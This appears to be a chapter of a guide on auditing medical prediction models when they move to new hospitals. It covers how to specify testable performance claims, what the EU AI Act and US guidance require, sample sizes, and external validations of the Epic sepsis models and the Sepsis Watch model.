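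A claim about AUROC alone can remain true even when the model fails at its cut-off. Suppose that, on a suitable scale, the scores of patients with and without pneumonia follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.88, a cut-off that catches 90% of the pneumonia patients also flags about 35% of the others. If a new laboratory analyser lowers every score by half a standard deviation, AUROC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order, but sensitivity falls from 90% to about 78%. At a hospital with 500 pneumonia patients a year, the number missed rises from 50 to almost 110.

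The claim should also cap the share of patients flagged, because a model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. And it needs a rule for patients who get no score. Freiesleben and Grote mention a field study in Thailand, where a model for detecting diabetic eye disease could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting. If an auditor leaves such cases out, a model can look accurate even if it is useless for many of a clinic's patients.

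### The reference value

An outside auditor should remeasure the developers' held-out score before using it as the reference. *Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine* (Schwarz, 2025) describes rebuilding a published system for detecting sepsis early, from data preparation to final evaluation. Schwarz had the original team's instructions but still got results that differed from the published ones, and had to investigate why.

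The model trained partly on local records, which scored 0.82 at the second hospital, would be a poor reference for a claim about stability. If patients there are harder to diagnose, its score falls too, so a comparison with it would hide most of the drop.

The hospital could also compare the model with the nurses' unaided judgement. That would show whether the model is worth having, but not whether its performance is stable. It is probably best to use the remeasured score from the first hospital as the reference and to consider current practice when setting the minimum acceptable score.

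### Four questions for finding the conditions

Freiesleben and Grote suggest four questions for working out which changes matter for a particular model.

**Does the setting of use resemble the training data?** Three more hospitals want to adopt the pneumonia model. Their patients and coding habits differ from those in the training data, and one hospital orders chest X-rays on a fixed schedule. The claim must therefore list each hospital as a condition.

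A setting can change over time. Pneumonia is more common in winter, laboratories replace equipment, and viruses mutate, so the claim should cover at least one winter and one summer, both later than the development data.

**Do people adapt to the model to get the result they want?** Loan applicants, for example, may make small transactions just to raise their credit scores. Emergency department patients have little opportunity to do this, but a nurse worried about a patient could round up their temperature to get them seen sooner.

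**Does the model change its surroundings?** Freiesleben and Grote imagine that patients who distrust algorithms avoid a hospital that uses one for triage, which changes who arrives. The pneumonia model could also affect its own measured performance. Only an X-ray can confirm a case, so if doctors X-ray mainly the patients the model flags, they will be less likely to find the cases it misses, and its sensitivity will look higher than it is. The claim can reduce this problem by requiring follow-up of a random sample of unflagged patients.

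Some answers will describe conditions that nobody can observe yet, such as a new virus. The auditor can list these for a stress test or state that the audit excludes them. A stated exclusion is useful to the hospital because it specifies when the assurance no longer applies.

### Why nobody can claim robustness to everything

The cat-and-dog classifier failed when every label flipped. If every patient's outcome flipped in the same way, an AUROC of 0.88 would become 0.12, so no minimum AUROC above 0.5 can hold under all conditions.

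Nobody expects this reversal in a hospital, so it is sensible to exclude it from the claim. But once the developers exclude one condition, they have to say which others they exclude. If they claim that the model is "robust to all realistic changes", they postpone that decision until after the test, when they have a reason to dismiss any condition in which the model failed as unrealistic.

### How much deterioration to accept

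A claim can limit the drop from the reference, set an absolute floor, or do both, which is usually best. A limit on the drop can reveal that a model depends on local patterns, even if its score is still respectable. If AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.81, the model passes a floor of 0.80, but the fall of 0.14 suggests that something important has changed and that performance could be worse at the next hospital. The same floor excludes a model that scores 0.70 everywhere, which would pass any limit on the drop.

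The tolerance should reflect the consequences for patients. Under the bell-curve assumption, if the false-positive rate stays at 35%, a drop in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.83 lowers sensitivity from 90% to about 83%. A hospital with 500 pneumonia patients a year would then miss about 33 more cases. If the hospital can't accept this, it needs a tolerance below 0.05, such as the 0.03 in the first example.

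The claim must also specify how to combine results from several sites. An average is steadier than results from individual sites, and it suits a health service that wants to know how many patients a model will help overall. But good results at one site don't help patients at another, so a claim about safe use should normally hold at every site.

Under a worst-site rule, a model may fail the audit because one site does badly by chance. If the model is equally good at 20 sites and each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest measurement will typically be almost 0.04 below the true value. This is a reason to test enough patients at each site, and perhaps to allow a repeat test under rules fixed in advance.

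### Subgroups

The choice of measure can decide the verdict on subgroups. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in the American criminal justice system. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. A false positive here is a person whom the tool rates as high-risk but who does not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, so that a given score meant the same risk for everyone. Invented numbers show how both can be right:

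| | Rated high-risk | Reoffend among these | Rated low-risk | Reoffend among these | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 of 60, or 33% |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 16 (20%) | 8 of 72, or 11% |

A given rating corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups, but people in group 1 who do not reoffend are three times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in the other group. An auditor who had not chosen a measure beforehand could conclude from the same data that the ratings are fair or that they are unfair.

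For the pneumonia model, AUROC among patients over eighty measures only how well the model ranks these patients against one another. The model could rank them well and still score them all too low, so that many with pneumonia fall below the common cut-off. The claim should therefore also include the model's sensitivity in this group.

Each subgroup listed in the claim needs enough patients and adds another chance that the model will fail the audit through bad luck, so the list should be selective. Good candidates are groups that were rare in the training data and groups for whom an error would be especially harmful.

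### What happens if the claim fails

A hospital that already depends on a model may explain away a bad audit result if nobody has agreed beforehand on what should follow from one. Mukundan and colleagues list four possible responses: narrowing the permitted use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim, and reconsidering the decisions it affected. Whoever writes the claim should specify in it which response follows each kind of failure.

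The claim also needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose doctors confirm pneumonia in 100 patients, of whom the model flagged 90. Up to 20 unflagged patients who never had an X-ray may also have had the disease. The sensitivity is then between 75% (90/120) and 90% (90/100). Mukundan and colleagues hold that when the evidence supports only a range, an action must be justified at every value in that range. If the claim requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, the hospital should therefore treat it as unproven and follow up the patients who had no X-ray.

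### A complete claim and two bad versions

With invented numbers, the full claim for the pneumonia model might read:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Version 2.1, for ordering the emergency queue and flagging adults with a score above 2.5% |
| Outcome | Pneumonia confirmed by X-ray within 48 hours of arrival, with follow-up of a random sample of unflagged patients |
| Reference AUROC | 0.88 for all patients and 0.84 for those over eighty, as the auditor measured them at the first hospital |
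| Conditions | The second, third and fourth hospitals, each in one winter and one summer |
| Required ranking | AUROC at least 0.80 and no more than 0.05 below the reference, in every condition |
| Required flagging | Sensitivity at least 80% and no more than 45% of patients flagged, in every condition |
| Subgroup | Patients over eighty must meet the same AUROC and sensitivity requirements, with their own reference |
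| Missing scores | A patient without a score counts as having the lowest score |
| Exclusions | Children, other hospitals, and any period after a change in the diagnostic criteria |
| Failure at one hospital | That hospital stops using the score and reviews the patients whom the model failed to flag |
| Failure at two or more | The developers withdraw the claim for all three |

For a group with reference value R, the AUROC requirement is

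AUROC ≥ max(0.80, R − 0.05)

This sets the minimum at 0.83 for all patients and 0.80 for those over eighty. The 0.83 comes from the limit on the drop. For the older patients, that limit would allow 0.79, so the floor of 0.80 applies instead.

Suppose the winter results for all patients at the three hospitals are 0.79, 0.86 and 0.87. The model fails at the second hospital, but it could pass under a looser claim.

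The first bad version is "The model has an average AUROC of at least 0.80 at the three new hospitals." The average is 0.84, so the model passes, but it would still pass if the AUROC at the second hospital were 0.67.

The second is "In normal use, AUROC stays within 0.05 of its reference value." This sets a numerical limit but doesn't specify the reference value or define normal use. After seeing the results, the developers could choose the partly local model's AUROC of 0.82 as the reference for the second hospital, which would make the drop only 0.03. They could also exclude that hospital by arguing that its unusual coding habits are not "normal use."

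### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and systems for certain sensitive uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows the wording now in force. Several articles cover parts of an audit claim, but they let the provider, the company that supplies the system, choose the most important values.

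| Part of the claim | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Metrics defined before testing (Article 9) and declared in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15) | Which metric to use |
| Tolerance | "Probabilistic thresholds" suited to the purpose (Article 9) and an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The number, and whether it limits a drop or sets a floor |
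| Conditions | Data that reflect the intended setting (Article 10) and disclosure of foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy (Article 13) | Which circumstances the tests must cover |
| Subgroups | Information on performance for specific groups "when appropriate" (Article 13) | Which groups, and how well the system must work for them |
| Failure | Staff who can detect unexpected performance and disregard the output (Article 14), and monitoring throughout the system's lifetime (Article 72) | How large a drop must lead to action |

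Article 9 comes closest to requiring a testable claim, since it forbids a provider to choose the threshold after seeing the results. But a provider could satisfy its wording with the first bad version, which names a metric and a number in advance. People could then still dispute whether an average over hospitals is "appropriate to the intended purpose". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

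The last two of Freiesleben and Grote's questions reveal narrower gaps. Article 15 requires measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. The pneumonia model is fixed, so this clause does not cover its influence on who gets an X-ray. Article 10 does require an examination for biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Article 15 also requires resilience against manipulation by "unauthorised third parties", but the nurse who rounds up a temperature is an authorised user. At most, the more general duty to be resilient to errors would apply.

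Most of these requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 9 to 15 until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product laws, including those on medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit these articles on the grounds that product law already gives equivalent protection.

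Article 72 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect so far, because its purpose is to check continued compliance with requirements that are not yet in force. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and no longer has to set a binding one.

Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Selling an unchanged model to a new hospital does not count as a design change, so it does not end the exemption, even though this kind of move lowered the pneumonia model's AUROC to 0.79.

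Technical standards may eventually fill in some details, such as test methods, but a general standard can hardly determine how many missed pneumonia cases a particular hospital should accept. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned harmonised standards, on quality management, has appeared.

### American guidance

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, includes an item, MEASURE 2.5, on showing that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the accompanying playbook recommends documenting assumptions, consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions tested. This advice is close to the list of conditions and exclusions in a good claim, but an organisation that follows it still has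 to choose the conditions and the tolerance.

NIST has also published a report on monitoring after deployment, with six categories that Vadlamani and colleagues adapt as targets for audits: the system's function, operation, interaction with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Deployment performance belongs to the function category. The categories help an auditor notice a neglected area, but they do not define how much deterioration is acceptable.

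Vadlamani and colleagues regard the lack of trusted specifications as a central problem for AI auditing. They point to the four-fifths rule as an exception. Under this American hiring guideline, a group's selection rate is a warning sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An auditor can check whether selection rates meet this threshold, even if the choice of four-fifths is open to dispute.

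The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on AI components in medical devices since 2019 and keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. Schwarz notes that an entry on the list indicates that a device has met the applicable requirements for entering the market. A hospital cannot infer from a listing alone that the device will perform within a given tolerance on its own patients.

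Explicit claims are becoming more necessary as regulators rely more on evidence from use. Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey warns that performance can decline unnoticed for months.

### An audit catalogue and the validity case

Schwarz's sepsis audit used a catalogue of 30 questions, which Schwarz and colleagues based on 34 of about 800 ideas, figures and other items they had collected from the literature. Two raters answered the questions for the sepsis system on a three-point scale, and Schwarz calculated how far they agreed. Using two raters makes the audit less dependent on one person's judgement. But they can agree that a team has dealt well with robustness without agreeing on how large a drop in performance would be acceptable.

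Schwarz also made small changes to the input data to see how one of the sepsis models responded. A model can pass or fail such a test only if the auditor specifies how large the changes may be and how far performance may fall. The catalogue is therefore useful for finding missing information, and the hospital can use the answers to write its claim.

The "validity case" of Mukundan and colleagues starts from the claim itself. An institution states what it wants to conclude from a model's output, gives its evidence and assumptions, and explains where the conclusion applies. The evidence must support three things:

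- **Construct validity:** the output means what the institution says it means.
- **Internal validity:** the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, and does not merely reflect a flaw in the data or the study design.
- **External validity:** the conclusion also holds for the people, circumstances, periods and working practices in which the institution will use it.

The hospital's table mainly concerns external validity, but its definition of the outcome also raises a question of construct validity, because "confirmed by X-ray" is not quite the same as "has pneumonia". The validity case adds independent review, which matters because the developers and a hospital that has already bought the model both have reasons to prefer a claim that is easy to meet.

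Mukundan and colleagues intend the procedure for claims as different as an applicant's diligence and a patient's diagnosis, so a single tolerance would make no sense. But they also insist on remedies, which demands more than a numerical threshold alone. After the failure at the second hospital, besides switching the model off, the staff would have to find the patients it had wrongly left at the back of the queue and check whether any still needed treatment.

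## Testing on labelled data from the new setting

The claim for the pneumonia model requires an AUROC of at least 0.83 and a sensitivity of at least 80% at three new hospitals. To check it, the hospitals need an external validation, in which they run the fixed model on patients from a place, period or population not used to build it and compare the predictions with what happened to them.

Independent researchers have repeatedly run such tests on a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hundreds of American hospitals use the model.

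### The procedure

1. Freeze the model, including the code that extracts its inputs, the rule for missing values and the cut-off. Any tuning on local records has to come before this step.
2. Choose the sites and periods. Include every eligible patient from an unbroken period, because patients with complete records may be easier to predict.
3. Fix the definition of the outcome, the time at which it begins, and which scores count. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics for sepsis, a high score an hour later is no longer a useful prediction.
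4. Compute measures of ranking, calibration and performance at the cut-off.
5. Compare the results with the claim, taking the margin of error into account.

AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. To check calibration, the auditor compares the predicted number of cases with the actual number. If the predicted risks of 3,500 patients add up to 350 cases and doctors find 246, the model predicts 42% too many. The auditor should repeat this comparison within groups of similar predicted risk, since overestimates in one group can cancel underestimates in another.

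The main measures at the cut-off are sensitivity, specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). A hospital that adopts another hospital's cut-off cannot assume that any of these measures will stay the same. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compare two tests of an Epic model that predicts death within a year. At the same cut-off of 45, the model's sensitivity was 63% among patients with metastatic cancer and 23% among people aged 65 or older.

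### Old records, silent running or a live pilot

Testing on old records is quickest because the outcomes are already known, but it can overstate a model's performance. If a nurse takes a temperature at 10:00 and enters it at 10:40, the database may list it under 10:00. The test would then give the model the temperature up to 40 minutes before it would have been available in real use.

Silent running avoids this. The model scores live patients, but nobody sees the scores, so they cannot influence treatment. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months. Patel and colleagues consider silent running the minimum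 before clinical use.

Only a live pilot shows how the model works when its users operate it. In the Thai field study mentioned earlier, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses in eleven clinics using Google's model for diabetic eye disease. The model had been accurate on stored images, but in the clinics it gave no grade for about a fifth of the photographs. The patients in those photographs had to see a specialist, and slow internet connections delayed results for others.

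Suppose such a model detects 90% of the cases in the photographs it grades but rejects the photographs of a fifth of the patients who have the disease. It then finds only 72% of all cases itself.

A pilot can also change the outcomes used to judge the model, because staff treat the patients it flags. It therefore makes sense to test on old records first, then do a silent run if the results are good enough, and only then start a pilot.

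### How many patients the test needs

The number of patients with the disease limits how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity s and a 95% margin of error m, the number of cases required is about

n = 1.96² · s(1 − s) / m²

To estimate a sensitivity of 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 246 patients who have the disease. If 7% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 3,500 patients to find that many cases.

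Prevalence also determines how many alarms are right. With prevalence p,

precision = sensitivity · p / ( sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p) )

The table applies both formulas to a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Prevalence | Patients needed for 246 cases | Correct alarms per 10,000 patients | False alarms per 10,000 patients | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
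| 10% | 2,460 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 7% | 3,514 | 560 | 930 | 38% |
| 2% | 12,300 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.3% | 82,000 | 24 | 997 | 2% |

The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, but nurses will probably treat alarms differently if they find that half are right than if they find that one in 43 is right. Sepsis is about as rare in children as it is in the last row. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models with an AUROC above 0.92. When these models were set to miss few cases, one in every 45 to 68 evaluations they triggered was for a child who would develop sepsis.

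Each hospital and each subgroup in the claim needs its own 246 cases for this margin. A hospital with 500 pneumonia patients a year will reach that number in about six months, but collecting 246 patients over eighty will take much longer. The auditors may have to accept a wider margin for that subgroup or extend the test to a second winter.

The margin of error also affects whether a model passes. By a standard approximation, an AUROC measured on 246 cases among 3,500 patients has a 95% margin of about 0.03. The second hospital's 0.79 has an interval of 0.76 to 0.82, entirely below the required 0.83, so the model clearly fails there. The third hospital's 0.86 has an interval of 0.83 to 0.89 and just passes. A result of 0.84 would be inconclusive, because the true value could easily be 0.82. The claim should specify in advance whether the measured value or the lower end of its interval must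 meet the requirement. For a model that affects treatment, the lower end seems the better choice.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, then tested it on about 38,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, and in 2021 they reported an AUROC of 0.63.

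In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap. Epic had counted all cases billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened.

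The timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics probably already suspects an infection. If late scores count, a model that gives patients on antibiotics a high score will look accurate, but the doctor will learn nothing new from it.

The drop from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore reflects a change of definition as well as a change of hospital, so not all of it can be attributed to distribution shift. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. But 0.63 was the relevant number for Michigan's decision, because the hospital wanted warnings of sepsis that its doctors had not yet recognised.

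The results at the cut-off were worse. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model raised an alarm in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. These are the patients an alarm could have helped most.

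Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low cut-off, which would produce more false alarms. This is true, but the system missed two thirds of the cases even at that cut-off, and a higher one would have missed more. The company also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. If the system caused that reduction, it might be worth using despite its modest accuracy, but we cannot infer that it did from an association alone.

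### Why one hospital says little about the next

A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

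Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each of the nine hospitals and combined them with two from Michigan:

| Hospital or study | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network hospital A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| Network hospital B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| Network hospital C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| Network hospital D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| Network hospital E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| Network hospital F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
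| Network hospital G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| Network hospital H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| Network hospital I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| Michigan, published in 2021 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
| Michigan, published in 2024 | 4.9% | 0.62 |

Hospital A contributed almost 234,000 encounters, so the interval for its AUROC is narrow, from 0.54 to 0.55. But this precision does not help predict the AUROC at hospital C, which is 0.18 higher. Patients at the same hospital share its laboratory, its staff's habits and its mix of illnesses, so adding more of them reduces the random error in that hospital's result but gives no information about how hospitals differ.

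Two intervals make the distinction clear. Let m be the mean of the results from k sites, s their standard deviation, and t the multiplier for a 95% interval with that many sites. If the sites are a random sample and their results follow a bell curve, then

interval for the average over all sites: m ± t · s / √k

interval for one new site: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

With 11 results, m is 0.65, s is 0.063 and t is 2.23. The interval for the average runs from 0.61 to 0.69, close to the 0.61 to 0.70 that Patel and colleagues calculated with a more elaborate method. The interval for a new hospital runs from 0.50 to 0.79, so the model could do no better than chance there or could reach the range that Epic reported. With more sites, the width of the first interval shrinks towards zero, but the second interval cannot become much narrower than the spread between hospitals.

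Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the results come from only two health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version, with values ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

For a fixed budget, testing a few hundred cases at each of ten hospitals is therefore much more informative about performance at an eleventh than testing several thousand cases at one. But a hospital that wants to know how the model performs on its own patients still has to test it on them.

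### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 external studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the results for the five models that had more than one study.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in external tests | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
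| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model's average performance barely fell, so a large drop is not inevitable. Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups of patients. The 0.63 for deterioration comes from a study of 500 patients with COVID-19, and the 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. The true averages could be lower than the table shows, because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

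Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital. The first point is fair, since only one external study of the second version had appeared by the time of the review.

### The second version

Two larger tests followed in 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 encounters at four health systems just after each began using the new version. At each site, they chose the cut-off that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

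| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | Precision | Sepsis cases left out | Sensitivity if those count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

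MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but its alarms are right less often than Oregon's, because sepsis is much rarer there.

The last two columns concern patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. The last column is the 60% multiplied by the share of cases that remained. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without help, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases will find that it catches fewer. The Thai clinics could have had the same problem with their ungraded photographs.

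The workload also depends on what counts as an alarm. The precision in the table treats each patient's stay as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A nurse may want to know whether a high score means sepsis within the next four hours. By that standard, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores for each correct one. Silencing further alarms for eight hours after the first would considerably reduce their number, but most of the rest would still be false.

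The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the sepsis literature. The old version's AUROC in this comparison was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with an average of 0.65 in the review. The difference between the old studies' results and the new ones is therefore not a reliable measure of improvement.

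The comparison cannot show why the new version is better, because it uses a different type of model and each health system had also tuned it on local records. The study tested four related models built by the same procedure, so it does not show how well an untuned copy would do at a fifth health system. Four sites are also too few to predict precisely how well a model built by that procedure would do at a new site. The interval for a new site, calculated on a scale that keeps AUROC below 1, runs from about 0.62 to 0.97.

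### What a change of definition or patients can do

Dutta and colleagues show how much the definition of sepsis matters. They trained a model on local records using the first definition in the table, then tested it unchanged on the same 198,494 encounters under each of three common definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
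| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | The CDC's surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUROC varies by 0.09 although the hospitals, patients and model are the same. This difference is as large as the pneumonia model's drop at the second hospital. An auditor who changed the definition between two tests could mistake such a difference for a distribution shift, or miss a real shift because the new definition offset its effect.

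The choice of patients can have an even larger effect. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for everyone but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Few of these people had sepsis, and the model could easily rule most of them out.

Easy cases in the test data raise a model's score. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above an admitted patient without sepsis 75% of the time, and above a patient who went home 97% of the time. If three quarters of the patients without sepsis went home, the AUROC is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92. If the hospital tests the model only on admitted patients, the AUROC is 0.75. Both values are correct, but the second is more informative for doctors on a ward.

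Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was predicting sepsis only after doctors already suspected it. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first test for lactic acid, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparently early warnings may therefore come after a doctor has become suspicious.

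The model's scores were also poor estimates of risk, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the scores, read as percentages, differed from the observed risk by about five percentage points on average, which is more than the share of patients who had sepsis (2.9%).

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

The best evidence that a sepsis model can work elsewhere without retraining comes from Sepsis Watch, which Duke University trained on records from October 2014 to December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives more detail for each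 site.

| Emergency department | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by that of guessing | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.6 | Precision at a cut-off of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 0.252 | 7 | 84% | 20% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 0.248 | 7 | 82% | 19% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 0.177 | 17 | 91% | 13% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 0.216 | 11 | 86% | 18% |

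AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision as one lowers the cut-off to catch more cases. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses scores about the prevalence, which is 0.01 at Green. The values in the table are therefore low partly because sepsis is rare. Green has the lowest AUPRC but the highest AUROC, and its AUPRC is about 17 times the score from guessing.

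Even so, at the same cut-off, Akron City would have had 29 alarms a day, about 23 of them false. At a cut-off of 0.1, the model would have caught 99% of the cases there but raised 147 alarms a day, of which one in 47 would have been correct.

The most impressive result is that one fixed model with one cut-off had a sensitivity between 82% and 91% at all four sites. Green and Wadsworth had 240 and 245 cases, almost exactly the number needed for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so the estimates are reasonably precise even for these small departments.

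How well the model's performance held depends on which AUROC for Duke is used as the reference. The preprint reports 0.882 on held-out patients from the original period and 0.943 on patients from a later one, but elsewhere in the text it gives 0.83. The AUROC at every site exceeded both 0.83 and 0.882, and the largest drop from 0.943 was 0.037, at Barberton. All the results therefore satisfy a tolerance of 0.05 for deterioration with any of the three references.

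The Ohio test was also easier than the Michigan one in several ways. Valan and colleagues used the same kind of sepsis definition that Duke had developed for the model, based on signs such as temperature, heart rate and white cell count. The model's inputs include vital signs and laboratory results, so it was partly predicting when its own inputs would cross certain limits. SEP-1, which uses similar signs, produced the highest AUROC in Massachusetts.

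The patients differed as well. The Ohio test included everybody who stayed at least an hour in the emergency department, and 3.4% of them had sepsis. At Duke, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, more than 20% of adults admitted through the emergency department develop sepsis under the local definition. These percentages describe different groups, and a high AUROC among all the emergency patients in the Ohio test doesn't show that the model would rank admitted patients equally well.

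Much of the research team worked for Duke, and others worked for a company called Cohere Med. Independent researchers have yet to repeat the results, though the team's affiliations are no reason to dismiss them. The four departments belong to one health system in one part of Ohio, so they give much less evidence about variation between hospitals than four unrelated sites would.

### A model for children

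*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) shows that a disappointing accuracy test is not enough to decide whether a model is useful. The researchers evaluated the sepsis model in two emergency departments of a large children's health system. They counted its alarms as staff would have experienced them, taking the cut-off and timing into account, and found that it predicted less well than the vendor had reported.

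Care nevertheless became somewhat faster after the launch. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. The time to the first large dose of fluid fell by about 17 minutes. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could easily be chance.

The study compared an earlier period with a later one, so other changes between 2021 and 2024 could also explain the faster care. The alarm led staff to hold a short meeting about the child, and the meeting may have helped as much as the prediction. To separate the two effects, a study would have to include departments that introduced the meetings without the model.

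### Why the results differ so much

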